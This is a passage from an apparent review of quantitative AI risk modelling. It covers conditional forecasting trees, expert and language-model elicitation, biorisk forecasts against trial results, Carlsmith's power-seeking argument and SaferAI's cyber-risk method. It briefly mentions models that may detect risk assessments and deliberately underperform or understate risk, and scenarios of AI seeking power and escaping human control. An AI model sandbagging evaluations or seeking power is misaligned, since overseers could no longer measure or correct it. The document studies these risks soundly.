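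In their notes on the process, the interviewers wrote that experts tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events, possibly because of how the questions were asked. They also wrote that they should have asked how likely each event was, which is important information for a tree.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and FRI used their answers, along with rankings from colleagues who stood in for experts worried about AI, to cut the list to 13. The final set also included ten popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The same eight superforecasters then spent longer rating all 23 questions, and eleven worried experts each rated a few.

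### What makes a question informative

A useful question has an answer that would change people's minds, and a fair chance of getting that answer. FRI's measure, the value of information, combines the two. Write U for the final outcome and c for the event in the question. The formula averages how far each possible answer would move the forecaster, weighted by how likely that answer is:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

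D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different one probability is from another. For a new probability q and an old one p:

D(q, p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 4% overall, 10% if an event with a 20% chance occurs, and 2.5% if it doesn't. These figures are consistent, since 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 4%. Moving from 4% to 10% gives a divergence of 0.0335, and moving from 4% to 2.5% gives 0.0034. The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.0335 + 0.8 × 0.0034, or about 0.0094.

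That number should be compared with the maximum, which is what a forecaster would gain from learning the outcome itself. For someone who starts at 4%, the maximum is 0.168, so the question would remove about 5.6% of the forecaster's uncertainty on average. An event with only a 1% chance would have to raise the risk to nearly 50% to be as informative, which is why the experts' preference for dramatic events was a problem.

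Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a different measure for a whole panel, the Evidence Ratio. It is the gap between the panel's average answers in the two cases, divided by how much its members disagree within each case. If the averages are 10% and 2.5%, and the standard deviations are 5 points and 1 point, the gap of 7.5 is divided by the average standard deviation of 3, giving a ratio of 2.5. The ratio tends to be higher for events that people would interpret in the same way, but it doesn't depend on how likely those events are. An organiser could reasonably want both numbers.

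### How the questions scored

By FRI's measure, nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten popular questions from forecasting sites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference. For 2050 to 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not significant.

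These comparisons use the superforecasters' ratings. The experts' ratings differed, as this selection of scores shows. Each score is a percentage of the maximum.

| Event | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of voting, banking or travel (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
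| Developers shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power (by 2050) | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AI system is both very capable and apparently aligned (by 2070) | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test (by 2030) | Forecasting site | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches human intelligence (by 2040) | Forecasting site | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, would change their estimates most if AI did concrete harm. The experts, who averaged 17%, cared more about whether anyone had built a capable and well-behaved system. The experts also rated a question from a forecasting site above most of those from the interviews, so the ninefold advantage may be due as much to the superforecasters as to the method.

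There are other reasons not to take the figure of nine very seriously. One superforecaster gave the question about voting and banking a score of 25%, so the other seven averaged only about 0.5%. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the forecasting sites. FRI had chosen most of the 13 interview questions because they did well in an earlier round, partly with the same superforecasters. It chose the sites' questions for their popularity, and the people who wrote them were not trying to predict extinction. I still think the interviews probably produce better questions.

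FRI also asked the superforecasters about combinations of four of the best questions. Seven took part, and each estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations and the risk of extinction in each. On average they thought the risk would be about 11 times as high if all four events happened, and about a third as high if none did. By then two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their overall estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may have changed their minds.

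### The branch that never resolves

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Over many questions, the best way to get a good score is to report what you really believe.

This arrangement works poorly for conditional forecasts, because organisers can score one only if its condition comes true. In the worked example, the event has a 20% chance, so four times out of five the organisers would have to discard the 10% forecast and score only the 2.5% forecast. Forecasters who want to win therefore have little reason to work hard on the unlikely branch, even though it is often the one a safety evaluator cares about. Only one branch ever happens, so no result can show whether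 the difference between the two forecasts was right.

Long delays make the problem worse. After the study, FRI put its extinction question, four of the indicator questions and four conditional pairs on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) gives the closing date of the series as 1 July 2100.

One partial remedy is to check that a forecaster's answers are consistent. The overall risk, P(U), must be at least P(U|c) × P(c), the part that comes from cases where the event c happens. Someone who puts the overall risk at 4% and the chance of the event at 20% can't consistently say that the risk would be 30% if the event happened, because those cases alone would contribute 6%. FRI's survey form caught such mistakes and prompted people to revise their answers. But any conditional risk up to 20% would pass the check in this example, so consistent answers can still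 be badly wrong.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* allows inconsistent answers in its measure of informativeness, on the grounds that a question that changes your mind about the outcome must have been worth asking. This is reasonable when someone is still thinking a problem through, but it works less well for a published estimate, because readers can't tell a change of mind from an arithmetic mistake.

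Karger and colleagues use reciprocal scoring, which divides good forecasters into two teams and rewards each person for predicting the other team's median forecast. The organisers can then score any question immediately, including one about a policy that no government will adopt.

Forecasters who are rewarded for giving the same answer might all settle on an easy one. If three forecasters win a prize only when their estimates of pandemic deaths over the next century match, they could all write zero. But if two of them know that the third always does the research properly, they can match that person's estimate only by doing the research too. The method therefore needs at least one such forecaster, and the others must believe that there is one.

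Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who predicted things like COVID-19 cases and oil prices a few weeks ahead. They told one group that they would score it on accuracy, another on closeness to a panel of superforecasters' predictions (reciprocal scoring), and a third that they would not score it. The first two groups' best guesses were about equally accurate, and both beat the third group's. On a measure that used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

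This shows that the method can make people try harder on questions about the next month. It provides little evidence about questions that won't be resolved for decades, where even the panel may have no idea of the answer. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that two teams can agree because they share a misconception.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for ignoring information that the other team doesn't have, which is a particular problem for AI evaluation. Karger and colleagues address this by using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But that calculation assumes that anyone could find the fact. An evaluator who has seen a developer's training records under a non-disclosure agreement knows things that the other team has almost no chance of discovering, and would still score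 better by ignoring them.

For a more modest test, FRI has suggested going back to its forecasters as the 2030 questions resolve and seeing whether they change their minds as they said they would. This would show whether they had meant their conditional estimates, though not whether the estimates were right.

### Language models as experts

Suitable experts are scarce as well as hard to score. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists, who thought that useful estimates required deep knowledge of both AI and a field such as cybersecurity, a combination few people have. Superforecasters might fill some of the gap, but the participants doubted that they could answer very technical questions well. Several researchers have therefore tried asking language models instead.

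Lorenz and Fritz ran a full Delphi process with language models in every role. They gave five copies of a model different characters, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer, and had another copy summarise their answers between rounds. Most of the work used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken.

In a simpler, single-round test, the panels estimated how well an AI agent had done on a set of hacking tasks, given the results of other agents. The two models were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests, the estimates became almost useless. The models were evidently using prior information about the agents, as a human expert would. But predicting a test score is easier than predicting what criminals will do with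 a model.

On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's panel came within 5 points of one of the human panels on average, much closer than the two human panels were to each other. Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than either. For sea levels in 2050 under high warming, both models' middle estimates were about half the human one. The models generally agreed with people most near familiar figures and least on distant dates and open-ended quantities, where the human experts were also least sure.

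The models were overconfident. Depending on the test, the ranges they gave contained the right answer only 39% to 80% of the time. Five characters played by one model are also a poor substitute for five experts. On the ransomware questions, changing the character moved the first estimate by 2.4 points on average, while changing the underlying model moved it by 4.8, so asking a different model is a better way to get a second opinion. After discussion, the characters' estimates differed by only half a point.

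Barrett and colleagues also found that simulated experts were less uncertain than people and predicted less total risk, and that the gap in predicted risk grew as the assumed AI model became more capable. In Lorenz and Fritz's version of the same study, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted more risk than people did when the assumed model was among the most capable. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on which model answers, which would make it difficult to correct. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, similarly found that language models' skill at forecasting real events varied sharply with the subject and wording of the question.

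Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is somewhat circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models may recognise when they are taking part in a risk assessment and give biased answers. A model that deliberately underperforms in a safety test could just as easily understate the risk. Policymakers may also trust a human panel more than a model, even when the panel's record is no better.

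One clear advantage of language models is that researchers can ask them again. Lorenz and Fritz reran the sea-level study with observations published since the original, and GPT-5.1's middle estimates fell by 11% to 28%. They found the ambiguity in the ransomware question by reading the models' reasoning, then reworded the question and ran it again. Researchers could also do this before a human study, to fix badly written antecedents before experts spend time on them.

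## What did experts say about biological risk if AI reached given capabilities?

FRI, which built the trees on AI and extinction, has also asked experts conditional questions about biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how likely this would be if AI models had certain abilities, or if companies and governments had adopted certain safeguards.

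### The July 2025 forecasts

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%. Of the 46 experts, 27 said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and most had a doctorate.

For each of 13 capability scenarios, the panel supposed that an evaluation in the first quarter of 2026 had given a particular result. The best-known scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about diagnosing and fixing problems in experiments. The median expert thought the risk would rise fivefold to 1.5% if an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on this test. This condition was well written because anyone with access to the model, the test and the teams' scores could check whether it had been met. Several other scenarios produced increases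 of similar size.

For the safeguards, the experts had to suppose that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. In the 50% case, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if two sets of safeguards were in place:

- AI companies would have to keep the weights of their frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training.
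- Major economies would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their orders and customers.

The safeguards also brought the risk close to the baseline in the 10% case.

Oddly, the experts gave a slightly higher median risk for the written test (1.5%) than for the influenza scenario (1.25%). It would surely be more worrying if half of all non-experts could make a virus in a laboratory than if an AI got a high mark in a virology exam. The difference may be noise, since these are medians from a few dozen people. But if the experts could judge the size of each effect at all precisely, the influenza figure should have been clearly higher. They may have meant something closer to "several times the usual risk" in both cases.

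The superforecasters and experts gave similar answers, unlike in FRI's study of AI and extinction. This may be partly because FRI recruited these experts mostly from laboratories, professional bodies and think tanks, rather than from among people already worried about AI.

Individual forecasts can differ widely even when group medians agree. When FRI later asked a different set of 77 forecasters almost the same baseline question, the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. Opinions in the July study also varied enormously on individual steps in an attack. The median expert thought 10% of science graduates would get past one practical obstacle, while a large cluster of experts put the figure far higher. On another question, the answers clustered at two extremes, partly because some participants seem to have misread it.

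### When the condition came true

The panel answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. The median respondent did not expect AI to match the best team of virologists until after 2030.

A model met the condition within months. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test, according to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* by SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test. Individual virologists had averaged 22.1% on questions within their own areas of expertise. The condition required more than beating individuals, so FRI and SecureBio compared o3 with teams and found that it matched a top-performing one. FRI thought that models had probably also met a second condition, which concerned long written answers about biological threats. By May 2026, the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61% on SecureBio's test, according to the Hindustan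 Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

TIME reported the study under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The reasoning seems to be that the experts said the risk would be 1.5% if AI passed the test, AI has passed the test, and so the risk is now 1.5%.

The first problem is that the experts gave a probability for 2028, after a result in early 2026. They did not say what the risk would be in 2025. If the result came a year early, 2028 could look more dangerous because models would have longer to improve, but governments and companies could also have longer to respond.

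The baseline is also easy to misread. It was the experts' overall forecast, so it already allowed for some chance that AI would pass the test. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the condition is met can be consistent only if they think the condition has at most a 20% chance, since 0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%. If they give it a 10% chance, the risk without it has to be about 0.17%. On those figures the test result is associated with a ninefold difference in risk, not a fivefold one. (Medians from a whole panel need not fit together in this way.)

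A forecaster who learned only that the condition had come true should move to 1.5%, but in practice forecasters learn other things too. Experts asked in early 2025 to suppose that AI would match the best virologists within a year or so were imagining something surprising. They may well have pictured much faster progress in general, with models that could also guide a beginner through real experiments. Models did pass the test, but they were of limited help to beginners in the laboratory. An estimate of the probability of an epidemic should now take into account the test result and everything else learned since, and it could be above or below 1.5%.

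The condition also concerned what a model can do alone, whereas the risk depends on what people can do with it. The Hindustan Times describes a Scale AI study in which biology novices scored 28% on the virology test with help from language models. That is better than the average expert but only about half what the latest models score alone. Even on a written test, the novices evidently failed to use much of the models' ability because they asked the wrong questions or ignored good answers.

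Safeguards also make it harder to tell which estimate applies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025, which should make 1.5% too high if the experts were imagining a world without them. But the conditions for the 0.4% figure have not all been met either. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights that summer. In July 2026 Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA and wanted screening rules to be compulsory, complained in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening in the United States still depended largely on voluntary cooperation. By November the US government had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire, but the experts had been told to assume that major economies in general would do so.

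FRI's later survey is the most direct evidence against reading 1.5% as the current risk. It began in or after August 2025, at least four months after o3's result, and the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. Its definition of the outcome was slightly broader, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should if anything have raised the estimates. FRI was asking different people, so the survey doesn't show that anyone failed to change their mind after saying they would. Some respondents may not have known about the test result, or may have given more weight to the new safeguards. FRI told TIME that it planned to go back to the original experts, which would be a much better test.

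Waiting until the end of 2028 will not show whether the risk was 1.5% or 0.3%, because a year without such an epidemic is almost equally likely either way. The chance is 98.5% under the first forecast and 99.7% under the second.

### A laboratory trial with an answer

The later survey also asked about a randomised trial whose results could be checked within months. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, was testing whether language models help novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on tasks modelling the steps needed to produce a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and some training in using language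 models, but nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers switched off. The main measure was how many people in each group completed all three core tasks.

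Five people in the internet-only group succeeded (6.6%), compared with four in the group with language models (5.2%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. Because so few people succeeded, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The success rate with models could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

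Some results suggested that the models helped a little. The group using them had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

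The models had scored high on tests, but SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with them and found that the models' advice was frequently wrong, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Beginners would have had trouble noticing the errors. Both groups of participants named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### Who predicted it best

FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column here is the second figure divided by the first.

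| | Internet only | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters were clearly the closest on the success rates themselves, although their predictions were still too high. If the true success rate with language models had been 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than one in 200.

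Virologists did worst, surprisingly, given how well they know the work. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, or underestimated how much harder it is with nobody to ask. But they did best at predicting the ratio between the success rates with and without language models. They expected language models to raise the success rate by only a third, a ratio of about 1.3, which is close to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated from all the tasks together. Someone who wants to know how much AI adds to the risk may care more about this ratio than about the success rate without AI, and the superforecasters had no advantage in predicting the ratio.

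Neither ranking is very reliable, because the differences between the groups were not statistically significant and there was only one trial. When Parry and colleagues scored 12 questions about the trial, the 15 most accurate people included no virologists; ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts.

In FRI's two studies, forecasters erred in opposite directions. They expected AI to take at least five years longer than it did to match the best virologists on a test, and then expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. They seem to have misjudged how much an AI's test performance translates into practical help. The 1.5% estimate depended on that judgement, because an AI that does well on a test can raise the risk of an epidemic only if it also increases what people can do.

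### How the forecasts moved

Three months after the first survey, FRI told the forecasters the results and asked them again about an epidemic in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

This is quite a small change for people who had expected 27% and learned that the answer was 5%, but it may be reasonable, because the trial tested models from 2025 and the question was about 2028. FRI's definition of a human-caused outbreak also included laboratory accidents and releases by anyone, and the trial provided no evidence about professional scientists or governments. The forecasters made larger cuts to their estimates of how many novices could complete the whole process of making a virus, which is closer to what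 the trial measured.

The forecasters also agreed much more the second time. Parry and colleagues say this is because the forecasters had seen both the trial results and one another's forecasts. It is impossible to tell how much each contributed. If the forecasters mainly moved towards the group, their closer agreement is weaker evidence about the risk than it seems.

FRI then asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of people using the models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without them, the median forecast for the risk of an epidemic in 2028 was 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if there was still no large effect. The forecasters therefore associated a fivefold improvement in novices' success with slightly more than double the risk. If half of those using the models succeeded, the median forecast was 1.3%.

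That last figure is close to the 1.25% that the July panel gave if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The two conditions are not identical, and the same institute wrote both questions, but the similar answers from different people are mildly reassuring. The later survey also makes the 1.5% for the virology test look too high, because its forecasters put the risk near that level only if about half of all novices succeeded in a laboratory.

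They did not expect this to happen soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of people using language models would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of them gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, a narrow range given how inaccurate most of their forecasts had been a few months earlier. They may have relied too heavily on the one result they had seen. The models of late 2026 are far better than those in the trial, and the July panel had already expected much slower progress on the virology test than occurred.

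### From novices' success to annual risk

FRI's forecasters estimated the probability of disaster directly from a trial result. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks this step into parts. It covers only epidemics that "lone wolves", meaning individuals or very small groups, cause deliberately and that kill at least 10,000 people.

The headline result differs between the full report and a summary on the website of GovAI, the research organisation that published the work. The summary gives an annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% (GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*), while the full report gives 0.15% to 1.0%. In the full report, 0.1% and 0.6% are the median estimates of Righetti's reviewers. Everything below comes from the full report.

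The higher figure depends on two trial results. A randomised trial would have to show that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus of influenza's complexity by ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. Another trial would have to show that AI helps them draw up attack plans that a panel of security experts considers satisfactory. Righetti also assumes that nobody adds further safeguards in response.

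The model multiplies the number of people in a group by the share who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who would not be caught or otherwise stopped, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic. It then multiplies the result by the likely death toll to get expected deaths. The table gives Righetti's central values before and after the two conditions are met, with their product in the last column.

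| Group | Number of people | Could do the laboratory work | Would try, per million per year | Annual risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.12% → 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.03% → 0.69% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01% → 0.21% |

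The totals are 0.16% and 1.14%, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% that Righetti got by running the model many times with randomly varied inputs. Most of the risk comes from trained biologists before AI helps anyone, and from graduates afterwards, because there are so many of them.

A trial would measure only one of the changes in the table, the rise from 1% to 11% among graduates. If nothing else changed, the total risk would roughly triple, from 0.16% to about 0.47%. The rest of the sevenfold increase comes from Righetti's judgements about what else would probably be true. AI good enough to help graduates this much might also help biologists and people without degrees, and more people might try if they thought they could succeed. These guesses are sensible, but a reader who accepts only the trial result should expect an increase less than half as large.

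The number of people who would try is the hardest to estimate. Nobody has carried out an attack of this kind, so Righetti compares it with other rare crimes, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. Different comparisons give rates that differ by at least a factor of ten. Some of the July panel's answers to this question were so high that Righetti suspected a misunderstanding. Largely because of this uncertainty, the 90% range for the risk after both conditions are met runs from 0.15% to 13%. The lower end equals the central estimate for the risk without AI's help.

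Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in spring 2025 and gave their own estimates.

| | Annual risk before | Annual risk after | Expected deaths per year before | Expected deaths per year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.0% | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| All reviewers (median) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Subject experts only (median) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5,000 | 7,000 |

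Righetti describes the reviewers' estimates as similar to the report's own, and they are, given how wide the ranges are. But the reviewers' estimates were not independent, because they had first read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning, and some individuals' ranges for the same quantity did not overlap. Righetti chose experts with different published views, which helps a little. For the risk after both conditions are met, the reviewers' figure is probably the better one to use, since it was lower than Righetti's even though they had read Righetti's arguments.

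Righetti's result is hard to compare directly with FRI's. FRI's forecasters considered an imaginary trial with a larger rise in success, from 5% to 25%, but added only 0.4 percentage points to the annual risk. Counting only lone attackers, Righetti adds about 0.9 points and the reviewers add 0.5. The results differ partly because Righetti includes smaller epidemics and assumes that AI also helps with planning. FRI's increase is also smaller in relative terms, partly because its baseline includes accidents and attacks by larger groups, which have little to do with how well novices perform.

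The Active Site trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 did not meet Righetti's laboratory condition. The success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with language models, and by a standard calculation, any true benefit from using them was unlikely to exceed about 7 points. The trial did not match the condition exactly, because it lasted eight weeks rather than three months and its tasks only modelled the full process. Its results also don't rule out that current models would meet the condition.

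Several of these sources involved the same people. Righetti was an author of the July study and a senior author of the Active Site trial, and FRI recommended the five superforecasters who reviewed the model because they had done good work for the July study. This is not improper in a small field, but it means that the similar baseline figures of 0.1% to 0.3% come partly from the same circle of people and are not separate confirmations.

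## How are conditional judgements combined into one risk estimate?

Righetti's model of bioterrorism multiplies several estimates, most of which assume that an earlier step has gone the attacker's way. Quantitative models of AI risk usually work like this. An analyst splits the path to a disaster into steps and estimates how likely each step is if the earlier ones have already happened. For a path with four steps, S1 to S4:

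P(harm) = P(S1) × P(S2|S1) × P(S3|S1 and S2) × P(S4|S1, S2 and S3)

This formula holds whether or not the steps affect one another, provided each estimate assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose criminals must first trick an employee into giving away a password and then install malware on the company's systems. A company whose staff fall for the trick probably has weaker defences than most, so the second probability should be higher than it would be for an average company. An analyst who used the average would underestimate the risk.

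The combined estimate is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. If each of four steps has a 30% chance, the product is 0.8%. If each has a 40% chance, the product is 2.6%, more than three times as high. Few experts could say confidently whether an unprecedented event has a 30% or a 40% chance. Their errors may partly cancel if some estimates are too high and others too low, but an expert who is too optimistic about one step is often too optimistic about the rest.

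The method comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Jackson and colleagues describe the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from one failure to its possible outcomes. Both rely on engineers being able to list most of the ways a reactor might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system because people use it for almost anything.

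### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this kind about AI is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power against people's wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each step in the calculation assumes that the previous ones hold.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | Product so far |
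|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build powerful AI agents that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Agents that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some agents seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
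| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control of its future | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked outside reviewers to put their own numbers on the same steps. Their totals ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to at least 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Those two figures correspond to averages of about 8% and 96% per step. Using the same steps did not make the reviewers agree on the risk, but it let readers see which steps they disagreed about, which is hard when people give only a total. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10%.

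Splitting an argument into many steps can lower the final estimate. People are often reluctant to put anything controversial above 90%, and ten steps at 90% each multiply to about 35%. People also forget that each step assumes the earlier ones have happened. By Carlsmith's fifth step, AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage that nobody managed to prevent, so anyone still picturing the present day will probably overrate the chance of stopping them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of Soares's institute, calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

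The bias can also make disaster look too likely. Someone who lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive can get a low chance of survival in the same way. One check is to calculate both the chance of disaster and the chance of survival. If they don't add up to 100%, at least one of them is wrong.

### From a test score to a sum of money

Carlsmith's steps were too broad to test a model against. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which the non-profit SaferAI published in December 2025, tries to connect each step to something an evaluator can measure. It aims to let evaluators say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level on a test, its expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year.

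SaferAI begins with scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, far too many to model. SaferAI keeps a small set, choosing ones that resemble past attacks or in which AI seems likely to make a large difference. It then breaks each scenario into four parts:

Annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

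In an invented example, 100 gangs each make five attempts a year. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success does $3 million of damage, so the expected damage is $30 million a year. If AI let each gang make ten attempts a year and raised the chance of success to 3%, neither change would look dramatic alone, but together they would raise the expected damage to $90 million a year.

The chance of success is usually the most complicated part, so SaferAI splits it into further steps, such as getting into a network and then taking control of it. It leaves out any step an attacker could do without and any that could fail only for a reason an earlier step already covers. It also avoids splitting a step when good data exist for the whole step. These rules are a reasonable answer to the worry about long chains, because they remove the steps most likely to lower the combined estimate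 without good reason.

SaferAI next estimates every part on the assumption that attackers get little or no help from AI. It uses past incidents and crime statistics, and an outside specialist checks the results. In one trial of this check, SaferAI secretly changed three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, before sending the full set to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. The trial involved only one expert, but the test needs few resources and other modellers could easily copy it.

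SaferAI then picks an indicator for each part of the attack that AI might change. In practice this is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for AI models, that resembles that part. A randomised trial with human participants would be better evidence, but trials are expensive and apply only to the models they test. A benchmark can be used on any model, but once models can solve nearly all of it, it can't distinguish a good model from a much better one. The modellers then have to find a harder benchmark and ask their experts again.

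The experts estimate how the benchmark relates to the attack, using the IDEA protocol and answering questions about the hardest task a model can solve. SaferAI defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten. It asks about roughly five tasks of increasing difficulty for each part and fills in the values between them. A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

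### Adding up the uncertainty

SaferAI uses simulation to combine the experts' ranges into one risk estimate. It turns each range into a curve showing how likely the expert thinks each value is. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every part from that expert's curves, and calculates the damage. After many repetitions, the results show how likely the damage is to exceed any given sum.

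When attackers have two routes to the same goal, the program calculates the chance that at least one works instead of multiplying the two chances together. If the routes are independent and have a 20% and a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%.

Calculating each expert's total risk and then averaging the totals can give a very different estimate from averaging the experts' answers at each step. Suppose one expert gives each of four steps a 20% chance and another gives each a 60% chance. Averaging at each step gives 40% per step and a total of 2.6%. The experts' own totals are 0.2% and 13%, which average 6.6%. Averaging at each step mixes the two views into a scenario that neither expert believes, and in this example it produces less than half the estimate given by averaging the totals.

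The simulation carries forward the uncertainty the experts expressed, so if their ranges were too narrow, the range for the total will be too. SaferAI is therefore rather optimistic in saying that this treatment of uncertainty lets it make overall claims with high confidence.

The curves also describe the experts' uncertainty about an average, such as the average damage from a successful attack, and not how much attacks vary. SaferAI accepts that this probably underestimates the total when a few attacks cause most of the damage, and recommends separately modelling extreme cases, which matter most for catastrophic risks.

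### What five experts made of the hardest task

In March 2025, SaferAI had tried out the link between benchmarks and attacks in the pilot that asked two panels about malware. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, studied one step of an attack on a large American company, in which criminals have already got in by sending deceptive emails and now need to develop and install malware. Professional forecasters provided the 25% baseline without AI.

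The five tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from competitions. The fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest task and five and a half hours on the hardest. The experts had to assume that the criminals could use the AI model freely, without being blocked by its safety training. A complete risk model would therefore also need an estimate of the chance that they could get such access.

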